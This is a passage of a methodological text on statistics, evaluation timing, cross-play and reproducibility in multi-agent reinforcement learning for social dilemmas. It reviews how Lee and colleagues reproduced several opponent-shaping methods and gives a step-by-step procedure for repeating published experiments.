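More test games can't replace more training runs, and they can make a result look far more precise than it is. Suppose each of the ten pairs plays 1,000 games. Treating all 10,000 games as independent gives an average reward of 2.2 with an interval of 2.18 to 2.22, nearly 40 times narrower than before. But a researcher has to repeat the training run to get an independent result, so the training run is the unit of replication.

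Lee and colleagues handle this correctly. Their method, Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS), trains a network that decides how an agent should change its policy, and then freezes that network. An agent that uses it starts with a random policy and plays a "lifetime" of 50 matches of 20 rounds, updating after each match. Lee and colleagues trained DUOS with five seeds. Against a rival that also had five, the 25 combinations of seeds played 128 lifetimes each, for a total of 3.2 million rounds. Their intervals for the tournament scores nevertheless come from resampling the seeds:

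1. For each trained method in each game, draw as many training seeds as it has, with replacement, so that some seeds appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recompute the scores, ranks and normalisation from the seeds drawn.
3. Do this 2,000 times and report the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

They state that they don't resample lifetimes. Applying the same procedure to the ten-run example, with each run's games kept together, gives an interval of 30% to 90% for the success rate, close to the exact interval.

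Resampling can't make up for a very small number of seeds. With three seeds, a resample picks the worst seed all three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so the 95% interval for a plain average runs from the worst seed to the best, and if all three score the same, it has no width. Agarwal and colleagues found that such intervals were too narrow with three runs even when they pooled 26 games. Lee and colleagues had three seeds for SHAPER, a rival to DUOS, and for every trained method in the Coin Game. DUOS's average normalised score over five games was 0.815, with an interval of 0.78 to 0.85, and SHAPER's was 0.713, with an interval of 0.64 to 0.78. These intervals probably understate the uncertainty about the gap between the two methods.

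Some of the other entrants, such as naive learners, have no separate training stage and learn from scratch in every lifetime. Each of their lifetimes is a complete run, so 128 lifetimes give 128 results. Lifetimes are enough to show that one DUOS network leads fresh agents to cooperate, but showing that DUOS training produces such networks takes more training seeds.

### When to score a run

A run's outcome can depend on when the researcher measures it, especially if the agents keep switching between cooperation and defection, as Compte's Q-learners do. Suppose the agents in a set of such runs cooperate in a fifth of the rounds on average, and nine runs in ten include at least one cooperative phase. About one run in five would count as cooperative if the researcher scored only the last round, but nine in ten would if the researcher scored each run by its most cooperative phase.

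Scoring the final checkpoint (the last saved policy) shows where learning ended, but the score depends on when the researcher stopped training. An average over the last part of training depends less on the stopping time. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, scores each seed by its mean return over the last 10% of training. If agents switch between cooperating and defecting during that period, though, the average again mixes different outcomes, this time within a single run. A pair that cooperates for half of the period and defects for the other half scores 2, a reward it earned in neither phase. Reporting the share of the period spent cooperating and the number of switches avoids this problem.

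Choosing the best checkpoint inflates results, as choosing the best hyperparameters does. If a defecting pair looks reciprocal by chance at 5% of its checkpoints, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent checkpoints will look reciprocal. The paper on CURL, an Atari method, used a scoring rule based on the maximum during training, and CURL seemed better than an older method, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same rule, it came out far above CURL's reported results.

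Gorsane and colleagues recommend scoring the best joint policy found during training, after testing it again on ten times as many episodes. Retesting removes most of the luck from the score. The rule makes sense for a team with a shared reward, because the team can save its best policy and use it. In a social dilemma, however, the rule would select the point in training when both agents cooperate, even if at least one was about to learn to defect. The score would then show only that the agents cooperated at some point in training. To show that agents learn to reciprocate, researchers need to evaluate the final checkpoint and several before it, and repeat the behavioural tests at each, since agents can stop retaliating while their reward stays the same.

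### Partners from the same seed and from different seeds

Two agents that train together may cooperate only because each has adapted to the other's habits. Researchers can check this by pairing agents from different runs. Suppose one run produces two TFT agents. Another produces two win-stay lose-shift agents that open by defecting and cooperate from the second round on. Each pair earns 3 a round in the long run. When an agent from one run meets an agent from the other, this happens:

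| Round | Win-stay lose-shift agent | TFT agent | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |

The pattern repeats every three rounds, so each agent averages 2. Both runs succeeded by the usual measures, but agents from one run can't cooperate with agents from the other.

Lee and colleagues ran this check on DUOS in the IPD. In self-play, both agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime, and pairs from different training seeds followed similar paths. DUOS's reward against itself averaged 2.93 across same-seed and cross-seed pairs combined. No pair can average more than 3, so if every combination of seeds had equal weight, the cross-seed pairs must have averaged about 2.9 or more.

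This is good evidence that the cooperation doesn't depend on identical copies. But it is a fairly easy version of the test, because the agents keep learning, have 50 matches to adjust to each other, and the five DUOS networks share a design and a training procedure. Against five of the rival shaping methods, DUOS earned only between 1.28 and 1.93 a round.

The normalised self-play scores in the same paper pair each method with a copy of itself from the same seed, except for one version of the earlier method M-FOS, which plays the partner it trained with. Playing a copy, a training partner or an unfamiliar agent tests different things, so a paper should state which it used. It should also report raw rewards beside normalised scores. DUOS has the best self-play score in the Coin Game tournament, but its pairs earned only 0.014 per step in the pooled results, while a variant trained purely in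 self-play earned 0.075.

As with the leagues described earlier, these pairings are not independent. Six successful runs give 30 pairings of the first agent from one run with the second agent from another, and each run appears in ten of them.

### A model results paragraph

The paragraph below reports the ten-run example. The number of successes and the rewards are those used above, and the other details are invented.

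> We trained ten pairs of agents from seeds 101 to 110, none of which we had used for tuning. Before training, we decided to count a pair as reciprocating if its agents earned an average reward above 2.6 with each other and each cooperated with probability below 0.3 after any round in which the other defected. Six pairs met this criterion (60%, exact 95% interval 26–88%), and the same six met it at each of the last five checkpoints. The other four ended in mutual defection, and no agent exploited its partner. The successful pairs earned 3.0 a round and the others 1.0, so we plot all ten runs because the overall mean of 2.2 does not describe any of them. We calculated the interval from the ten training runs, not from the 1,000 test games each pair played. When we paired agents from different successful runs, both kept cooperating in 22 of 30 pairings. Naive learners with the same tuning budget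 met the criterion in none of ten runs (0–31%).

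## Repeating published experiments

Even carefully reported runs all depend on one team's code and choices. In this field, other researchers usually test a published result only when they need the older method as a baseline for their own. Lee and colleagues did this for eight opponent-shaping methods before their tournament, and documented it unusually well. They started from each method's published settings, trained with new seeds and, where possible, compared the outcome with a number from the original paper.

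### What the eight methods do

LOLA and POLA calculate how the partner's next learning step would respond to a change in the agent's own policy. The other six methods influence the partner without simulating that step.

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), by Lu and colleagues, treats a long series of matches as one larger game in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next match. In the IPD, the M-FOS agent sees both players' current policies after every match before choosing its next one. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to earn as much as possible over the whole series, so it learns which policies push a learning partner toward behavior that benefits it. Lu and colleagues reported that the M-FOS agent earned −0.51 a round against a naive learner, which earned −2.14. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1 in that game and mutual defection −2, so the M-FOS agent was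 exploiting the naive learner. To get two M-FOS agents to cooperate, they used meta-self-play, a training schedule that starts with naive learners as partners and gradually replaces them with the other M-FOS agent.

SHAPER, by Khan and colleagues, is a simpler relative of M-FOS. A single network plays every round and keeps its memory from one match to the next, so it can detect how its partner is changing. Khan and colleagues proposed it for longer and more complex games, and trained it with evolution strategies, which try many random changes to the network's weights and move the weights towards the changes that earned more reward.

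COALA-PG, by Meulemans and colleagues, also uses an agent whose memory spans several matches, and its update credits each move for its effect on the partner's later learning. With it, they again found extortion of naive learners and cooperation in mixed groups.

LOQA, by Aghajohari and colleagues, assumes that the partner chooses each move with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the move's estimated value to the partner. If defecting is worth 2 and cooperating is worth 1, the modelled probability of cooperating is e/(e + e²), or 27%. If the agent retaliates, so that defecting is worth only 0.5, the probability rises to 62%. The agent can therefore work out how its own behaviour changes the partner's, and the update rewards changes that help the agent. Aghajohari and colleagues reported that LOQA agents learned a policy similar to tit-for-tat (TFT) in the IPD, and that in the Coin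 Game they cooperated with each other and resisted an always-defector.

Advantage Alignment, by Duque and colleagues, reduces the same idea to a change in the policy-gradient update. A move's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent expected. An ordinary update makes moves with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment uses this number instead:

own advantage + βγ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (partner's advantage)

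Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for its partner, with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, so βγ = 0.27. If the game has gone well for the agent and its past advantages sum to +3, the result is −0.5 + 0.27 × 3 × 1 = +0.31, and cooperation becomes more likely. If they sum to −3, the result is −1.31, and cooperation becomes less likely. An ordinary learner would use −0.5 in both cases. Duque and colleagues reported that their agents "consistently" learned a TFT-like policy in the IPD.

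Zhou, Hong and Kao introduced Reciprocator in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024). Its agents receive an extra reward for raising a partner's returns if the partner has raised theirs, and for lowering them if the partner has lowered theirs. The paper's Coin Game results include the share of its own coins that a naive learner collected when it trained alongside a Reciprocator.

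### What the checks found

The table lists the checks that bear most on cooperation and shaping.

| Check | Target or pass rule | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA with exact gradients, IPD | Paper's average reward: −1.06 | −1.04 | Match |
| Outer POLA, one-step IPD | Authors' code and published results | Same to within a billionth | Match |
| M-FOS against a naive learner, IPD | −0.51 ± 0.1 and −2.14 ± 0.2 | About −0.48 and −2.18 in both runs | Pass |
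| M-FOS against a naive learner, Coin Game | Two of three runs with returns of at least 33.2 for M-FOS and at most −18.5 for the learner | Two of three; returns of 70.9 and −75.0 | Pass, stronger than the paper |
| M-FOS in self-play, Coin Game | At least 15.4 in two of three runs | 8.7, 14.4 and 22.4 | Fail |
| SHAPER, IPD | 3.15 | 2.97; one of three runs passed | Fail |
| Reciprocator, IPD, paper's formula | Five of eight runs | 0 of 8 | Fail |
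| Reciprocator, IPD, released code | Five of eight runs | 8 of 8 | Pass |
| Reciprocator, Coin Game | Learner's own-coin share above the bar, controls below it | Four of four runs, but also one of two controls | Uninformative |
| COALA-PG against naive learners only | Return of at least 0.40 | 1.38 and 1.40 | Pass |
| COALA-PG in a mixed group | Recovery score of at least 0.5 | 0.035 | Fail |
| LOQA, IPD, paper's settings | TFT-like policy in two of three runs | 1 of 3 | Fail |
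| LOQA, IPD, released code's settings | TFT-like policy in two of three runs | 0 of 3 | Fail |
| Advantage Alignment, IPD | TFT-like policy | 0 of 6 | Fail |

It is now well established that LOLA agents learn to cooperate when they use small tables and exact gradients. Hutter, Zhao et al., and Meulemans et al. all reproduced this result with their own code and different versions of the update.

Most of the other experiments that replicated cleanly test a shaping agent steering a naive learner. In the M-FOS and COALA-PG experiments, the shaping agent exploits the learner, so the results provide little evidence about reciprocity between equals.

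Most of the checks failed when learners had to cooperate with each other by sampling games instead of using exact gradients. The main exception is M-FOS in the IPD, where two agents trained by meta-self-play earned 2.99 out of a possible 3. Lee and colleagues had no published figure to compare that with, so they list it in their tables without judging whether it was reproduced.

SHAPER's failure doesn't contradict Khan and colleagues' results. They trained and tested it on 100 matches of 100 rounds, while Lee and colleagues' tournament used 50 matches of 20 rounds. A model trained in the original format earned 3.63 in that format but only 2.67 in the tournament format. Retraining in the shorter format recovered about 31% of the loss, less than the half that the check was testing for. These results mainly show that SHAPER's ability to exploit a learner depends on how long it has to do so.

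### Why the repeats went wrong

#### Papers and code that disagree

Researchers often write a settings table by hand after the experiments, and the configuration files that ran the experiments can say something else.

| Method | In the paper | In the authors' code |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, matching pennies | Learning rate of 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| M-FOS, self-play | Training schedule described only in words | Share of naive partners falls by 0.0015 per update in the IPD and by 0.005 in the Coin Game |
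| SHAPER, IPD | 25 memory units, 5,000 generations, learning rate of 0.01 | 16 units, 1,000 generations, 0.1 |
| SHAPER, Coin Game | Learning rate of 0.01 | 0.1 |

Lee and colleagues measured how the learning rate affects M-FOS in matching pennies, a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. M-FOS earned 0.134 with the learning rate printed in the original paper and 0.194 with the one in the code, while the paper reported 0.20. Anyone who used the printed value would have gotten a result about a third lower than the reported one, and might have blamed the method.

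For SHAPER, the number of memory units in the configuration file is consistent with the parameter count that Khan and colleagues report elsewhere in their paper, so the file is probably right about that. This doesn't show whether the file also has the right number of generations. Lee and colleagues trained SHAPER for the 1,000 generations in the file, and if the correct number was 5,000, they gave it a fifth of the intended training.

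The Reciprocator checks are the clearest evidence in the appendix. The paper's formula failed in all eight runs, and the released code passed in all eight. If both versions were equally likely to pass, a split this extreme would occur about once in 6,400 tries. The code therefore differs from the paper's formula in some way that affects the result.

Duque and colleagues disclose that their implementation differs from their main formula. The formula discounts the agent's past advantages, so in round 16 the previous round counts 4.4 times as much as the first. In an appendix, they say that their implementation adds up past advantages without discounting and divides by the number of rounds so far, because this "works better in practice". A reader who programs the main formula would therefore implement a different method.

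#### Papers that disagree with themselves

Aghajohari and colleagues give two lengths for LOQA's training in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, 4,500 iterations in the text and 7,000 in a figure caption. The difference matters because LOQA agents retaliate less after long training. Aghajohari and colleagues also give two discount factors for the Coin Game, 0.7 in the text and 0.96 in the settings table. A retaliation five steps later keeps 17% of its value with 0.7 and 82% with 0.96. A researcher who uses the wrong discount factor may remove the incentive that LOQA is supposed to exploit.

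Duque and colleagues describe a Coin Game in which losing a coin costs 3 points instead of the standard 2. They also give two different memory lengths for their Commons Harvest agents, 30 and 15 steps. Small errors like these are common in long papers, and often only the released code shows which number is right.

#### Missing code and missing payoffs

Meulemans and colleagues released no code for COALA-PG, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper. Their version learned faster than the published curve, and they had to cut its optimiser steps from the paper's eight per iteration to one to match the published pace. The rebuild therefore differs from the original in some way, which could also explain why the mixed-group result did not appear with either number of steps.

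Duque and colleagues released code for Advantage Alignment, but not for their iterated prisoner's dilemma experiment. Lee and colleagues tried to adapt the released code, and when that failed, they rebuilt the method on LOQA's code. Duque and colleagues' paper doesn't give the game's payoffs, so Lee and colleagues used LOLA's payoffs for three runs and added 1.5 to each payoff for three more.

Adding a constant to the payoffs has only a mild effect. An advantage is the difference between what happened and what the agent expected, so the constant cancels out once the agent's estimates have adjusted. Multiplying the payoffs has a much bigger effect, because the shaping term multiplies two advantages together. In the example above, the past advantages of +3 gave a push towards cooperation of +0.31. If every payoff is halved, the three advantages become −0.25, +1.5 and +0.5, and the result is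 −0.25 + 0.27 × 1.5 × 0.5 = −0.05, a slight push towards defection with the same β. All six of Lee and colleagues' runs used payoffs on one scale, so those runs don't rule out a larger scale in the original experiment. LOLA's payoffs were still a sensible guess, because the same research group had used them for LOQA.

#### A bar that ordinary learners cleared

In the Coin Game check of the Reciprocator, the naive learner's share of its own coins had to reach 0.52 in at least three of four runs and average at least 0.56. Control pairs of two naive learners had to stay at or below 0.52. The learners trained with a Reciprocator averaged 0.617, and all four reached 0.52. But one of the two control pairs scored 0.531, above the limit, while the other scored 0.473.

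The bar of 0.52 was too low. Learners that take every coin score about 0.5, and the controls' standard deviation was roughly 0.04, so the bar was only half a standard deviation above chance. The Reciprocator may still have had an effect, since both controls scored well below 0.617, but two controls are too few to tell. Lee and colleagues were right not to count the check as a pass.

Without the control runs, four successes out of four would have looked like a clean reproduction.

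### How much the failures prove

Four of the checks required success in two of three runs. This rule can pass an unreliable method or fail a reliable one, as the following table shows. The last column gives the rule Lee and colleagues used for the Reciprocator in the IPD.

| True success rate | Passes "two of three" | Passes "five of eight" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% |
| 60% | 65% | 59% |
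| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

If each of the four methods or versions had a true success rate of 80%, at least one would fail 59% of the time, but three or more would fail only about 3% of the time. Three failed, so some of these results are probably harder to obtain than their papers suggest, though the checks can't show exactly which.

M-FOS in Coin Game self-play is the least convincing failure. Its three returns average 15.2, which would have fallen just short of the 15.4 bar under a rule based on the average, and one of the two failing runs missed by only 1.0. Lee and colleagues also trained M-FOS on the same schedule in their own version of the game, which adds a "stay" action, and got returns of 30.0, 26.0 and −3.5, so the method evidently works in some runs and not in others.

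For Advantage Alignment, none of six runs succeeded. The upper end of the exact two-sided 95% interval is then:

(1 − p)⁶ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/6) = 0.46.

All six runs of the rebuilt method failed, which excludes a true success rate above about 46%. This figure pools the runs from both payoff tables, so it assumes that the tables are equivalent. For either table alone, three failures in three runs exclude only rates above 71%.

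This limit applies to Lee and colleagues' rebuild, and the original may differ. The rebuild used LOQA's code, and LOQA itself failed in all three runs with the settings from that code. A single problem, such as a changed software library, could have caused both failures, in which case they would count as only one piece of evidence.

Whether LOQA's result counts as a failure also depends on what Aghajohari and colleagues claimed. They wrote that "a LOQA agent is able to reach" a TFT-like policy in the IPD, and their figure shows the policy of one agent. One success in three runs supports that claim, but only weakly supports the stronger claim that LOQA usually learns reciprocity.

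Lee and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, because they were promoting a rival method, DUOS, and a method that fails its check can't beat DUOS in the tournament. But several of their choices went against that interest. They entered the Reciprocator with the code that worked, gave M-FOS the learning rate that worked, and warned readers that their M-FOS was stronger in the Coin Game than the published one. Their paper is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review.

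Their account also has gaps. They print full settings for the methods that entered the tournament but not for LOQA and Advantage Alignment, the two they excluded. They don't report which cooperation probabilities they counted as a TFT-like policy or which ones their failed runs reached, so a reader can't tell whether those runs defected throughout or narrowly missed a strict threshold. They also don't mention asking Duque and colleagues for the payoffs.

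### Other evidence about the same methods

The original authors don't seem to have published a reply yet. The later successes with Advantage Alignment come from its inventors and their colleagues, so they aren't independent, but they show how reliable the method is when its inventors use it.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used Advantage Alignment to train the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the IPD and on two games in which agents divide items they value differently. In the IPD, agents earned an average of 2.96 a round with the shaping term, and 1.0 in every run without it. The comparison is a good control because the two versions differ only in the term that is supposed to produce cooperation.

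Even so, two of eight runs ended in greedy play. Six successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 97%. The IPD average is too high for two of eight runs to have failed, which suggests that the failures came from the other games.

The success also depended on components that the original update doesn't include. In one of the item-dividing games, training against stored earlier versions of the agent was essential. Removing it cut the average reward from 111 to 83, about what greedy agents earn. In the other game, Trust-and-Split, agents exchange messages before dividing coins, and the method needed a different way to estimate advantages, which compares each game with others that share the same random conditions. When Piche and colleagues used the same settings with another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, all three Trust-and-Split runs broke down after about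 400 training steps and produced malformed text.

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a published simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. They first found that the simulation wasn't a social dilemma at its default settings. Giving investors very strong incentives to favour climate-friendly companies hardly changed the final wealth or the money spent on reducing the risk. Selfish learning clearly left the group worse off only after they made that spending 70 times as effective. Advantage Alignment agents then reached the highest total wealth. Anyone who repeats an experiment in a complicated environment should also check that it is a social dilemma at the settings they use.

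Aghajohari and colleagues tested POLA, a rival to their own method, LOQA, in the Coin Game with the settings from POLA's public code repository. On the 3×3 grid, POLA agents earned −0.03 per step against an opponent that always defected, slightly better than LOQA's −0.05. The test therefore reproduced POLA's resistance to exploitation.

LOLA has done worse in the Coin Game. Zhou, Hong and Kao left LOLA-DiCE, a version that estimates its gradients from sampled games, out of their comparison on that game. They cite Yu and colleagues (2022), who found that it achieved no significant results there, even with a simplified reward that both agents share. Zhao and colleagues also failed to reproduce the cooperation reported in the 2017 paper when they ran LOLA.

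### A procedure for repeating an experiment

1. **Run the released code before changing anything.** If the authors list their seeds, start with those. Aghajohari and colleagues list seeds 42 to 51. If the code succeeds on the listed seeds but not on new ones, the published runs were probably lucky. If it fails on the listed seeds too, the likely causes are a different software version or code that isn't the version behind the paper.
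2. **Compare the paper with the code line by line.** Write down every difference in settings, formulas, payoffs and training length before training, when no result can influence which version looks right. Ask the authors about anything missing.
3. **Fix the target and pass rule.** Take the target from the claim, since "can learn" and "consistently learns" need different evidence. Give numerical targets an upper limit as well as a lower one, because a result far above the published one, like M-FOS's in the Coin Game, also means that the two experiments differ.
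4. **Choose enough runs for the rule to mean something.** With 20 runs and a pass mark of 14, a method with a true rate of 80% passes 91% of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% passes 6% of the time. Under "two of three", the second method would pass half the time.
5. **Include controls.** Run the same code with the shaping term switched off, on as many seeds as the method itself. Set the bar well above the range of scores that an ordinary learner reaches.
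6. **Change one thing at a time.** Start from the version that works and move towards the paper's description, rerunning the test after each change. The change that breaks the result identifies the setting that matters.

The last step needs some judgment because settings interact. The SHAPER paper lists a learning rate one-tenth of the one in its code and training five times as long. Lowering the learning rate alone could make training fail because it would be too short. It makes sense to change the learning rate and training length together, and the network size separately.

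The procedure takes little computing time for small games. At 15 minutes per LOQA run in the IPD, the ten listed seeds would take 2.5 hours, 20 new seeds another 5, and 20 control runs about 5 more. Saving the policy regularly during training would also settle whether 4,500 or 7,000 iterations is the right length, without additional runs. Lee and colleagues' six LOQA runs would have taken about an hour and a half at that speed, so computing time was no reason to stop at three per version.

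If a paper's code is unavailable and a rebuild fails, the researcher can fairly conclude that the paper doesn't contain enough information to reproduce its result. They would need the original code or several independent rebuilds to fail as well before concluding that the method doesn't work.
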